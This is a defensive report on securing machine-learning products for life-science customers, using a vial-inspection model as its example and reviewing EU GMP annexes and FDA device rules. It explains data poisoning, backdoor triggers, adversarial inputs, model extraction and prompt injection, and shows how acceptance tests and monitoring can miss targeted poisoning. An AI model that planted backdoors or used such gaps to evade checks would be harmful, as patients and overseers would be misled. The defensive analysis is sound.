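# How suppliers of machine-learning products secure models, training pipelines and data for life-science customers, and how they prove it

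## Suppliers, regulated customers and what has to be protected

A machine-learning model is software that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes them until the model's outputs fit the examples. Drug makers, laboratories and hospitals buy products containing such models for work ranging from designing molecules to dosing insulin. The supplier is the company that develops or sells the product. Many buyers are regulated customers, which means they must answer to an authority for how they use the product. Securing the product means keeping attackers from changing what the model does and from learning secrets in the model or its training data. Regulated customers also need proof that the supplier has done this, because an inspector may ask for it.

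### Who sells what to whom

In drug manufacturing, the German machine maker Syntegon supplied the biotechnology company Amgen with a syringe-inspection machine that includes a deep-learning model. The model distinguishes air bubbles at the rubber stopper from foreign particles, which conventional vision software often confuses. Syntegon reported average improvements for one inspection station of 70 percent more particles detected and 60 percent fewer false detections, but it gave no absolute rates. Amgen's plant engineers trained the model with Halcon, vision software from a third company, MVTec, according to Packaging Connections' *Amgen Invests in AI-Assisted Packaging Inspection*.

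Drug discovery has its own suppliers. In January 2026 Chai Discovery, a San Francisco company that builds models for designing molecules, announced that the drug maker Eli Lilly would use its platform. Chai will also build a model for Lilly's exclusive use and train it on Lilly's proprietary data. Lilly is also a supplier. Its TuneLab platform gives biotech firms access to models trained on years of Lilly's research, and in June 2026 Chai agreed to offer some of its models there. A leak of the training data could give competitors the results of years of work, whereas a wrong prediction at this stage mostly wastes laboratory time.

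PathAI (2025) supplies a cloud-based tool, first called AIM-NASH and now AIM-MASH AI Assist, that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in clinical trials for MASH, an inflammatory liver disease. The EU's medicines agency, EMA, gave the tool its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method, and the US regulator, the FDA (2025), followed in December 2025. The tool scores fat, inflammation and scarring. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials* explains that pathologists look at the whole slide as well as the tool's output before they accept or reject the scores.

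In the medical-device case, a hospital buys an insulin pump in which a model controls the dose. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) puts AI-controlled pumps and ventilators in the highest of its four risk classes because their failure could kill a patient. The council is a coalition of US hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device firms that advises the government.

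### Who answers to the regulator, and who holds the evidence

GxP refers to the good-practice rules on making, testing and studying medicines, including good manufacturing practice (GMP) and good clinical practice (GCP). Early discovery research mostly falls outside it. A company under GxP must validate its computerised systems, which means producing documented proof that each system does what its intended use requires. The company writes down what it needs from the system, tests the installed system against those needs and keeps the records for inspectors. It then puts the system under change control, which means it must assess and document each change before making it. The company keeps these duties even when it buys the system from a supplier. The industry usually follows GAMP, a framework from the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE. ISPE's GAMP guide to AI covers supplier assessment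 and adversarial attacks on data and models (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, *New GAMP® Guide Provides Framework to Achieve High-Quality AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*).

With a bought model, the material for that proof often sits in another company. The supplier may hold the training data, the training code and the weights, while the drug maker holds a working product and a manual. The draft EU rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would still have the drug maker keep and review the documentation of a model that a supplier trained and tested. (PIC/S is an international scheme of medicines inspectorates.)

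Stevanato Group sells inspection equipment and a platform for training inspection models. Its engineers help customers with image collection, model development and qualification, and the images are stored on a cloud platform that runs on Microsoft's Azure. A drug maker that uses the service must answer to its regulatory inspector for the model, though the model's history is largely on Stevanato's platform. Storage depends on Microsoft, a sub-supplier with which the drug maker may have no contract for this purpose. Stevanato's product page describes the platform's security as multifactor authentication and encrypted communication. These measures control who can log in and who can read the traffic, but they don't ensure that the images are labelled correctly.

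The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that hospitals also know little about the subcontractors and open-source parts behind an AI product, and that suppliers don't report some AI-specific risks, including leakage of training data. The warning is based on practitioners' judgement rather than a measured rate. Suppliers have an understandable motive for withholding information, since weights and training methods are commercial secrets and the data may belong to another customer.

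Some customers have a larger role. Amgen's engineers trained their own model, and Lilly provides the data for its exclusive model. A customer in Lilly's position has an additional concern because its confidential data passes through the supplier's training pipeline.

Medical devices differ because the company that owes the regulator evidence usually holds that evidence. The firm that sells an insulin pump is normally its legal manufacturer, so it must satisfy the device regulator that the pump is safe. The hospital still has to run the pump securely and depends on what the manufacturer discloses. If the manufacturer bought the pump's machine-learning model from a software firm, it owes the regulator evidence that the software firm holds.

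### The example product: a camera that rejects defective vials

The example from here on is a model that a drug maker buys from a supplier to inspect glass vials filled with a sterile injectable medicine. A camera photographs every vial, the model classifies each image as "accept" or "reject", and the production line removes the rejects.

Mahler, Folzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* that manufacturers must inspect every container of a sterile product after filling and closing it, and that if they automate the job, they must qualify the machine against manual inspection. They classify defects by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Most severity scores run from 1 to 5, but any defect that may break sterility gets 51, and a total of 51 or more makes a defect critical. A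 crack in the vial wall is critical because it scores 51 × 1 × 2 = 102, while a fibre stuck to the outside of the glass is minor.

The model can therefore discard good medicine (a false reject) or let a cracked, unsterile vial reach a patient (a false accept). Manufacturers often check a random sample after the full inspection, but this is unlikely to catch a rare miss. If one cracked vial remains in a batch of 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it.

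### The training pipeline, step by step

The training pipeline consists of the data stores, code, computers and steps that turn raw data into a released model. The attack definitions below largely follow the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, but use this report's terms where the names differ.

**Collection.** The supplier gathers thousands of images of good and defective vials, from the customer's line or from several customers. The asset to protect is this image store, and the main threat is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model learns something wrong. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, which on a filling line might cause many false rejects. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, such as vials with one kind of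 hairline crack, and is much harder to notice.

**Labelling.** People, or an older machine, mark each image as good or defective. The model learns to reproduce these labels, so they need as much protection as the images. In label flipping, a form of data poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels, for example by marking cracked vials as good. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images but cannot change the labels. A second person who checks the labels would catch the flipped ones but could miss the altered images.

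During training, the assets to protect are the training code, the software libraries, the computers, and any ready-made model the supplier starts from. An attacker at this step can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the vial model might work perfectly except that it accepts any vial with a certain small mark on the cap. Vassilev and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor through data requires control of some training images and a way to put the trigger in front of the camera later. A closed filling line makes the second part difficult for an outsider, but less difficult for someone who works at the plant or supplies the caps. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights or the training process directly instead of the data, and a supplier that builds on someone else's poisoned model may inherit the fault.

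**Testing.** Developers hold back a test set of images that the model has never received and measure its errors on them. (They also use a "validation dataset" to tune the model during development, which is unrelated to computerised system validation.) The test set and its results need protection because anyone who can alter them can make a bad model pass. A bad model can also pass if test images accidentally get into the training data, because the score then partly measures memorisation. A test that nobody has tampered with can still miss a backdoor, because an attacker picks a trigger that is rare in normal use and the test set probably won't contain it.

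**Release.** The supplier freezes the model's weights, packages them with the inspection software and ships them to the plant. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* recommends freezing the weights and then applying the validation methods already used for inspection machines. The weight file needs protection from both tampering and theft. An attacker who replaces it in transit bypasses every earlier check. Stealing the file is the most direct form of model extraction, because it gives the attacker the whole model.

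Once the model is in operation, it receives live images, and an attacker no longer needs access to the supplier. An adversarial input is deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output, often through changes too small for a person to notice. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model run slowly and use more power, which could hold up a fast production line.

Other attacks on a running model need only query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers:

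- Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data.
- Model inversion, which NIST calls data reconstruction, rebuilds features of the training data.
- Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as how common a certain defect was.
- Model extraction by query copies the model's function from its answers.

The harm from revealing whether an item was in the training set depends on the product. Few people would care about one photograph of a vial, but a patient's biopsy or one of Lilly's molecules would matter a great deal.

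Prompt injection is an attack on products built on language models. The application combines its own instructions with text from elsewhere, and an attacker hides instructions in that text for the model to follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user who types the text, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a document or web page that the application later retrieves. An assistant that summarises batch records is exposed to this attack, but the vial camera is not, because it doesn't take text as input.

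Models can also go wrong in operation without an attacker, for example when a new lamp above the camera changes the images they receive. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) lists drift, the gradual loss of performance as conditions change, alongside data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

### What ordinary software security leaves open

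Access control, patching and encryption remain the first line of defence. Most attacks on the early steps of the pipeline begin with a stolen password, an unpatched server or an employee with too many permissions, and more advanced defences do little for a supplier that neglects these basics. However, if a supplier trains on data from the public internet, an attacker can poison the training data without breaking in, by publishing malicious content for the supplier to collect.

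The deeper gap comes from how a model acquires its function. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule and a reviewer can read it, but the code that trains a vial-inspection model contains no rule about cracks. ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes an industry project that trained ResNet-50, a standard type of image network, with widely used software libraries. The team had 2,500 images that people had inspected. For another 17,300, it reused the results of the existing inspection system, which was known to reject good vials, and the network learned to reject good vials too. A code review would not have found the fault because it was in the labels.

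The same project also showed how much training data alone can change a model's performance. The first version recognised only 8 of 37 wrongly rejected vials as good. After the team added more varied training images and retrained the model, it recognised 24. An attacker who can change the training data could use the same method to make a model worse.

Faults learned from data can also get past the people who check the outputs. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes such a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company had built a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing deviations, and its quality team approved every rating. Comparing months of results showed that one site never received a high rating. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging,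 and the model rated events low or medium when their reports lacked words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible on its own. Nobody attacked this tool, but an attacker who carefully poisoned training data would also aim for faults that reviewers miss.

Encryption has a similar limit. It can keep the training data secret during training, but the finished model may still reveal some of that data through its answers, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Patching is also harder for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and ship the fix, but a supplier with a poisoned model has to find and remove the bad data and usually retrain the model. The customer then has to assess the changed system.

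Defences designed for models help, but few come with guarantees. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. The evidence for most defences is that they have worked so far. A supplier's test results therefore need a date and a list of the attacks tried, so that the customer can tell what they cover.

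A supplier can offer documentation written for regulators, controlled experiments on comparable models, and attack tests on the product itself. It can provide records that a computer can check: signatures on model files, provenance (where data and models came from and what was done to them), and an AI bill of materials that lists the product's models, datasets, libraries and outside services. It can also complete questionnaires, show certificates, allow audits, accept contractual duties and disclose past incidents.

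## What medicines regulators expect of a supplier's model

European rules on making medicines apply to the drug maker, not the company that sells it a model. They affect the supplier indirectly, when the customer's quality department asks for records that an inspector may want to see. Two annexes to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) matter most: Annex 11, which covers every computerised system used in manufacturing, and a new Annex 22, which would add requirements for AI models. Formally they only interpret GMP law, but inspectors hold plants to such annexes, and companies that export to the EU have to meet EU GMP wherever they operate, as the industry author Brian Drapeau notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026).

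### Annex 11, in force and in draft

The version in force, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), does not mention machine learning, but several of its clauses apply to a bought model. Clause 3.1 requires a formal agreement with any third party that provides, installs, maintains or modifies a system, including by remote access. This covers a supplier that retrains the vial model over a remote connection. Under clause 4.5, the drug maker should take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the developer worked under a suitable quality management system. The need for an audit depends on a risk assessment (clause 3.2), and a model that can let a cracked vial through would be hard to classify as low-risk. Inspectors may also ask for the supplier's quality-system and audit information under clause 3.4, so a supplier cannot expect only the customer to see its audit report.

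A model that a supplier trains for one customer's vials probably counts as bespoke. If so, clause 4.6 requires a formal process for assessing and reporting quality and performance at every stage of the system's life cycle. The glossary's list of stages runs from requirements through programming and testing to retirement. It does not include training, but a careful customer would count training as a stage because it gives the model its function.

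The security section's four short clauses require the drug maker to restrict access to authorised people, match its controls to how critical the system is, record each time access is granted or withdrawn, and record who entered or changed data and when. A supplier can support all of this with ordinary IT practice.

The proposed replacement, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, went out for comment in July 2025 and would expand those four security clauses to twenty. The drug maker would have to run an information security management system, separate its networks with firewalls, install security patches promptly and isolate machines that no longer receive them. Critical systems that face the internet would need regular penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for ways in. Another section would ban shared accounts for anyone who can change data or settings. These duties fall on the drug maker, but they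 limit what a supplier can sell to it. An inspection computer that stops working after an operating-system patch, or that has one login for the whole shift, would put the drug maker in breach.

The draft also addresses tampering. Clause 4.5 requires the drug maker to assess how vulnerable its data are to "deliberate or indeliberate" alteration and how likely anyone is to notice. Audit trails must record who changed what, when and why, with the old and new values, and no user may edit the trails. Periodic reviews should look for undocumented changes, for example by comparing a system's actual configuration with the approved one.

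The PIC/S draft keeps the drug maker fully responsible even where it relies on a supplier's testing. The drug maker may reuse that testing only after an audit or "thorough assessment" of the supplier's procedures and documents. Clause 7.4 requires that the documentation be accessible from the drug maker's own site and that someone there be able to explain it, with the supplier's help if necessary. This could be awkward for a supplier that regards its training method as a trade secret. Where the supplier runs the system as a service, the draft also lists nine matters for the contract to cover, including audits, notice of security problems and the drug maker's chance to test new versions before release.

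Neither version covers much of the training pipeline. Both apply to systems used in manufacturing, which on a plain reading do not include the supplier's labelling tool and training servers. Those systems are covered mainly through the customer's duty to assess the supplier, and how thorough that assessment is depends on the customer's own view of the risk. Two drug makers could buy the same vial model, and one might audit the labelling while the other only sends a questionnaire.

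### Draft Annex 22, clause by clause

Annex 22 deals more directly with the model. PIC/S limits the draft to critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Within these, it covers only models that are static (they do not keep learning in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). The vial model qualifies because the supplier freezes its weights before release and it sorts images into "accept" and "reject", which is the example used in the draft.

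Clause 2.2 obliges the customer to hold and review documentation for a model, even if a supplier built it. A summary report is not enough, because the documentation includes the approved test plan, the reasons for choosing the test data and a justification for every excluded image. Clause 7.4 also requires keeping the test data itself, the access records and, where relevant, the physical test objects, which for the vial model could include cracked vials stored in a locked cabinet.

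The most detailed security requirements concern the test set. Clause 6.1 requires measures to ensure that nobody uses test data in "development, training or validation" of the model. ("Validation" here has its machine-learning sense. ISPE (2025), commenting on the draft for the industry, asked for another word because Annex 11 uses this one for computerised systems.)

The draft offers two ways to keep the data apart. The tester can capture the test images after training has finished, or someone can split them off from a common pool before training starts. If the supplier splits a pool, clause 6.2 applies:

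- The developers must never have had access to the test data.
- The repository needs access control and an audit trail that logs each access and each change.
- No copies may exist outside the repository.

The last point is harder to meet than it looks, since image files end up in backups, on laptops and in e-mail attachments. Clause 6.3 also calls for a record of which data the supplier used for testing, when, and how many times. The count matters because a team that repeatedly tests and adjusts a model on the same images gradually fits the model to them, even without training on them.

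Clause 6.4 extends the separation to physical objects. Plants often keep a set of known defective vials for qualifying inspection machines. If the supplier trained the model on photographs of that set, new photographs of the same vials would not be an independent test, unless the features the model uses are independent. Under clause 6.5, staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small to manage this, such a person may work on the model only when paired with a colleague who has not had access. A start-up with four engineers could comply, but it would need records of who worked with whom.

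A customer can avoid much of this by photographing fresh vials at its own plant after the supplier has frozen the model. The supplier's developers cannot have used images that did not yet exist, so the customer does not have to rely on the supplier's access logs.

After testing, the model goes under change control. Clause 10.1 covers changes to the model, the system around it and the process, including the physical objects that the model receives as input. A new cap colour would need an assessment and perhaps a retest. Clause 10.2 requires "effective measures" to detect any unauthorised change to the model but does not specify a method. A plant could compute a hash of the weight file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash recorded at approval. A supplier's digital signature would also show who issued the file.

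Clause 10.4 requires regular checks that the input data still fall within the range for which the model was tested. It is meant for cases like the deviation-rating tool that was trained on data from a sterile site and then used to rate events at a packaging site. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the drug company later tightened its change control to require a formal change and an assessment before any use at a site missing from the training data.

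### Whether these controls would catch an attack

Draft Annex 22 does not mention poisoning, backdoors or adversarial inputs. It supplements Annex 11 and leaves general security to it. EMA has not decided whether Annex 11 already covers tampering and unauthorised access sufficiently or Annex 22 needs to address them. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), which announces an expert workshop on the draft, includes this question. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gives the topic the shortest presentation, 25 minutes at the end of a nine-hour day, compared with 75 minutes for validation and lifecycle management.

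The draft's controls would detect some attacks, though they may not have been written with attackers in mind. If an intruder swaps the weight file at the plant, a fingerprint check will detect the swap unless the intruder can also change the reference value. The check won't detect earlier tampering in the supplier's pipeline, because the plant would have recorded the fingerprint of the corrupted file.

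The acceptance test would probably detect crude poisoning. If someone flips enough training labels to make the model accept many cracked vials, the errors will show up on a test set with correct labels, and clause 5.3 suggests that several experts verify those labels independently. The same test would expose unintended faults, such as the one in ISPE's inspection project, where the network learned from an older machine to reject good vials.

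Targeted poisoning is harder to catch, and whether a test catches it depends on how finely the tester divides the test set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 defective vials, 10 of which have one kind of hairline crack. A model that misses only those ten still catches 99 percent of the defects. The draft lets the drug maker treat that crack as a subgroup with its own acceptance criterion, and the model then scores zero out of ten. But even a model that catches all ten could still, at 95 percent confidence, be missing up to a quarter of such cracks. The tester would need about 60 vials without a miss to bring that figure below 5 percent. Clause 5.2 requires "adequate statistical confidence" for each subgroup but gives no number. An attacker who knows the test plan can also choose a defect that it leaves out.

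A backdoored model would most likely pass the test, since the trigger will lie outside the intended use that the test set has to cover. Section 8 of the draft calls for techniques such as heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that drove a decision. A heat map might expose a model that relies on the cap instead of the glass, but only on an image that contains the trigger. Input monitoring may also miss the trigger if its metrics average over thousands of images, because one marked cap in 10,000 will barely change them. The draft also suggests an "undecided" result when the model's confidence is low, but a backdoored model can give its wrong answer with high confidence.

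The draft's largest omission is training data, which has no section, although test data has two. A supplier that changes a label in the test repository therefore needs an audit-trail entry, but no clause expressly requires one for the same change in the training set. Many comments on the draft asked for a section on training data and bias. In Cuddy and O'Connell's interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group behind the draft, said industry wanted guidance on showing that training data are representative, relevant and "appropriately controlled", and that the drafting group was considering how to respond. The commenters seem to have been more concerned about bias than sabotage, but a record of who changed which label would help against both.

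Annex 22 hardly covers theft, and draft Annex 11 addresses it only through general measures such as access control and encryption. GMP exists to ensure that medicines are safe and their records are accurate, and a competitor who copies the vial model's weights harms the supplier rather than the patient.

### The dispute over generative models

The exclusions in draft Annex 22 are its most contested part. The draft excludes models that keep learning in use and models whose output can vary for the same input. Under the draft, companies should also not use generative AI or large language models in critical GMP applications. They may use them in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

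ISPE wants regulators to allow all of these models in critical applications if the company can justify the use with a risk assessment. It argues that the exclusion would hold back innovation, that the draft divides applications into critical and non-critical although risk comes in degrees, and that the draft never defines the "direct impact" that makes an application critical. It also finds the draft too detailed, and thinks regulators should state what they want and let industry decide how to achieve it. It would drop or shorten clause 2.2 because Annex 11 already covers documentation. In clause 6.1 it would keep the requirement that test data stay out of development and training, and delete only the sentence on how to achieve this. It would delete clause 6.2 and merge it into the clause on staff, but its replacement wording keeps the access control, the audit trail and the ban on stray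 copies, so suppliers can reasonably expect those requirements to survive in some form.

The strongest argument for the exclusion is that several of the draft's own controls do not work for a language model hosted by another company. Drapeau, who thinks the ban may not last, describes the problems. A drug maker cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it cannot inspect. It cannot put a model under change control if the provider can alter the weights or built-in instructions without notice. A language model's next-word probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so the "undecided" threshold loses its meaning. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text, so it may not show how the model reached that answer.

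People in this dispute tend to overlook a security benefit of determinism. If the same image must always give the same result, the plant can rerun a fixed set of reference images every week and treat any difference in the results as a sign that something has changed. Frozen weights similarly allow the fingerprint check. Determinism does not make a model trustworthy, since a deterministic model can still carry a backdoor. Customers of hosted language models often have neither determinism nor frozen weights.

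But excluding language models by name is broader than this reasoning supports. A supplier could install a language model with fixed weights on the customer's own servers and switch off the random sampling that makes its answers vary. The customer could then detect changes much as it does for the vial model, yet the draft would still exclude the product. The unknown training data would remain a problem, and so would prompt injection. The draft has not had to address prompt injection because it excludes language models, but a final text that allowed them would need to.

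Companies can fall back on human review, and the draft lets them test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The company must then include that person's responsibility in the description of intended use and monitor their performance as in any other manual process. Drapeau would also qualify each reviewer for a particular system, version and task, with tests such as spotting a fabricated reference. He concedes that reviewers may be unable to see the errors they have to catch, and that people tend to trust automated output.

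Regulators have moved some way towards industry's position. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a February meeting, EMA's notes show, industry associations asked for generative AI to be allowed in critical uses under a "robust risk-based framework". Cuddy said in May that the drafting group would decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model to the model's impact on product quality and patient safety. On 30 June EMA heard from experts in public about guardrails, the technical limits placed around a model, and on 1 July the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private. Among other things, EMA asked the experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and how customers can keep track of changes and remain able to audit when the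 AI runs in a cloud supply chain.

Annex 22 had not been finalised by 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft. In February EMA expected to publish it by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the inspectors to deliver final versions of both annexes to the European Commission in the fourth quarter. A supplier signing a contract now should assume that the wording will change during the product's life.

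### Principles and industry guidance

According to Drapeau, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 for medicines instead sets out a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. It does not exclude any type of model in advance. Existing US rules already apply to careless use of AI. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records that its quality unit had not adequately reviewed.

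EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten short principles that the two agencies have agreed on. They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence anywhere from nonclinical studies to manufacturing, so they also apply to products outside Annex 22, such as a tool that scores biopsies in a clinical trial. Principle 3 calls for AI to meet the relevant cybersecurity standards but names none. Principle 6 is more useful to a customer because it calls for a detailed, traceable and verifiable record of where data came from, how the developer processed them and which analytical decisions followed. It also calls for protection of sensitive data. For the vial model, the record would show which line each training image came from, who labelled it and why the team discarded others. That would fill part of the gap that draft Annex 22 leaves around training data,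 but the principles are a foundation for later guidance and contain no pass-or-fail test for suppliers.

ISPE's GAMP guide to AI, published in July 2025, is the only guidance on medicines discussed here that explicitly addresses attacks on models. The guide is not binding, but drug makers follow GAMP widely, so a customer's GAMP specialist may ask a supplier about poisoned data before any inspector does.

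A supplier may advertise its product as "Annex 11 compliant" or "ready for Annex 22", but most of the duties in Annex 11 belong to the customer, and the text of Annex 22 can still change. Customers can use the clauses to decide what to ask for, but they can confirm that a supplier kept its developers away from the test images only from its access logs or from an auditor who has read them.

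## What device regulators and general AI law require

Medicines regulators reach the supplier of a vial model only through its customer. Device law and the EU's AI Act apply to the company that puts the product on the market, so the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump has to satisfy the authorities itself. Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and Article 15 of the AI Act are legally binding on companies within their scope. The FDA's non-binding guidance on device cybersecurity describes what the agency expects, but a manufacturer can meet the statute in another way. The FDA's recommendations on AI-enabled devices are still in draft, and the European standard on AI security, ETSI EN 304 223, is voluntary.

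### Section 524B: the US statute

Congress added section 524B in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that include software the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a Bluetooth radio, a USB port or a serial port counts as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online. An insulin pump that exchanges data with a phone app therefore qualifies.

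The duties fall on whoever applies to the FDA to market the device. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists five types of application. The list includes full premarket approval and the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The applicant must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after launch, including coordinated disclosure, a procedure for handling and publishing flaws that the company or outsiders discover;
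- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones;
- provide a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to refuse to accept an application that does not meet these requirements, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also prohibits failing to maintain the security processes or provide the patches.

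Congress wrote these duties for ordinary software, and they don't fit trained models well. The bill of materials must list software components, but the statute does not mention weights or training data. A manufacturer could list the library that runs the dosing model and leave out the ready-made model on which the dosing model was built. A manufacturer that retrains a poisoned model may also need a new authorisation, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance. The FDA says the "related systems" that manufacturers must secure include their update servers, but its examples do not include training servers or labelling tools.

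A software firm that sells only the dosing model to the pump maker has no direct duty under section 524B, because it submits no application. The pump maker will still make demands of it, because the US rules on device quality systems have, since 2 February 2026, incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to ensure that suppliers meet their requirements. The vial camera is not a medical device, so none of these rules apply to it.

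### What the FDA expects in an application

The FDA issued the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, the day after the new quality-system rules took effect. It replaced the June 2025 version and mainly aligns the text with those rules. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the agency used a procedure reserved for minor changes. The recommendations cover all devices that contain software, even those that cannot connect to anything, though the FDA expects less documentation where the security risk is low.

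The core of the file is a security risk management report, which starts with a threat model. The threat model identifies where an attacker could get in, what harm could follow and which countermeasures apply. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its traffic. The threat model should also cover risks from the supply chain, manufacturing, updates and disposal. The guidance does not mention training pipelines, but the threat model is the best place for a manufacturer to address its own.

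Safety engineers normally estimate how likely a fault is. The FDA considers this unworkable for attacks, because past data do not predict them, and recommends instead rating how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The difference matters for backdoors, which ordinary use almost never triggers but an attacker can trigger at will.

The architecture section of the file consists of diagrams and explanations that show the system from at least four angles, which the FDA calls views:

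- The global system view shows the device and all its connections, including cloud services and update servers.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the system would withstand an attack on many devices at once. A tampered weight file sent to every pump in a hospital would belong here.
- The updatability and patchability view traces the whole path of an update from the manufacturer to the device.
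- Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, such as programming a pump or delivering a dose.

The manufacturer then has to show that its controls work. The tests the FDA recommends include penetration testing, code analysis, scans for known vulnerabilities, and fuzz testing, which feeds the device malformed inputs to see whether it fails. A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA recommends submitting that firm's original report instead of the manufacturer's summary. Testing should continue after release, for example once a year. A customer can apply the same criteria to any supplier's test report, even if the FDA does not regulate the product.

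The guidance also recommends that manufacturers record what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took to produce and how long it took to reach devices in use. These figures go to the FDA, but a hospital could reasonably ask for them too. Manufacturers should give hospitals the software bill of materials in machine-readable form, a list of network ports, instructions for secure set-up and the date security support ends.

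The main text of the guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one technology covered by the general security objectives. The guidance is weakest for machine learning where it deals with changes. The FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. For such a change, the manufacturer still provides a bill of materials and refers to its earlier vulnerability plan, but it can replace most of the other documents with short statements about critical vulnerabilities and recent fixes. A retrained dosing model seems to qualify because only its weights change, yet retraining can introduce poisoned data. The FDA reserves the right to consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer could still ask for more. But a hospital cannot infer from the clearance of a retrained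 model that anyone checked the new training data for tampering.

### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published on 7 January 2025, fills part of this gap. Its cybersecurity section lists seven risks that an attacker could cause or make worse. Four are data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, data leakage, and model evasion (the use of adversarial inputs). The draft describes the other three as follows:

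- **Overfitting.** The attacker makes the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data.
- **Model bias.** The attacker manipulates training data to create or increase a bias, plants a backdoor, or exploits a bias in a ready-made model.
- **Performance drift.** The attacker gradually shifts the input data until the predictions get worse.

Overfitting, bias and drift usually arise without an attacker. Including them is sensible because their effect on patients can be the same as an attack's, but it makes the cause harder to establish. If a pump's doses slowly become less accurate, the cause could be a change in the patient population, a worn sensor or someone tampering with the data. Performance monitoring can reveal the decline but not its cause.

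Under the draft, a manufacturer should add AI-specific points to its threat model and risk assessment, provide security use case views that cover the AI, and describe its controls against data leakage, namely access control, any encryption and the removal of identifying details. It should also explain why its security testing, which includes at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, suits the model's risks. The draft does not set out separate evidence for each risk.

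Fuzz testing and penetration testing are both useful, but neither can show that a model is free of poisoning. Fuzz testing concentrates on malformed input, while a poisoned dosing model can respond to a well-formed glucose reading with a plausible but wrong dose. A penetration tester might find a way into the training server without learning whether somebody used it a year earlier. The more demanding part of the draft is the explanation of why the tests fit the model, because it gives a reviewer grounds to object if a manufacturer lists poisoning as a risk and offers only these two tests.

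The draft also suggests example controls for three groups of threats but does not require them. Against poisoning, a manufacturer could check and clean its data, look for anomalies, and use cryptographic hashes, which reveal only changes made after hashing. Against evasion, the FDA suggests strict input checks and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to handle them. Against forged data that cause overfitting or bias, its suggestions include continuous monitoring and differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model. The FDA warns that adversarial training and differential privacy can both reduce accuracy, and manufacturers should explain how they handled the trade-off. This trade-off affects a pump's safety because a model that is harder to attack but doses less accurately could harm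 more patients than it protects.

Watermarking, one of the suggestions in the forged-data group, seems misplaced there. It hides a mark in a model so that the owner can later prove ownership, which may help after a theft but does not stop forged data. The examples include no group for model theft or inversion, so a manufacturer has to choose its own controls for these.

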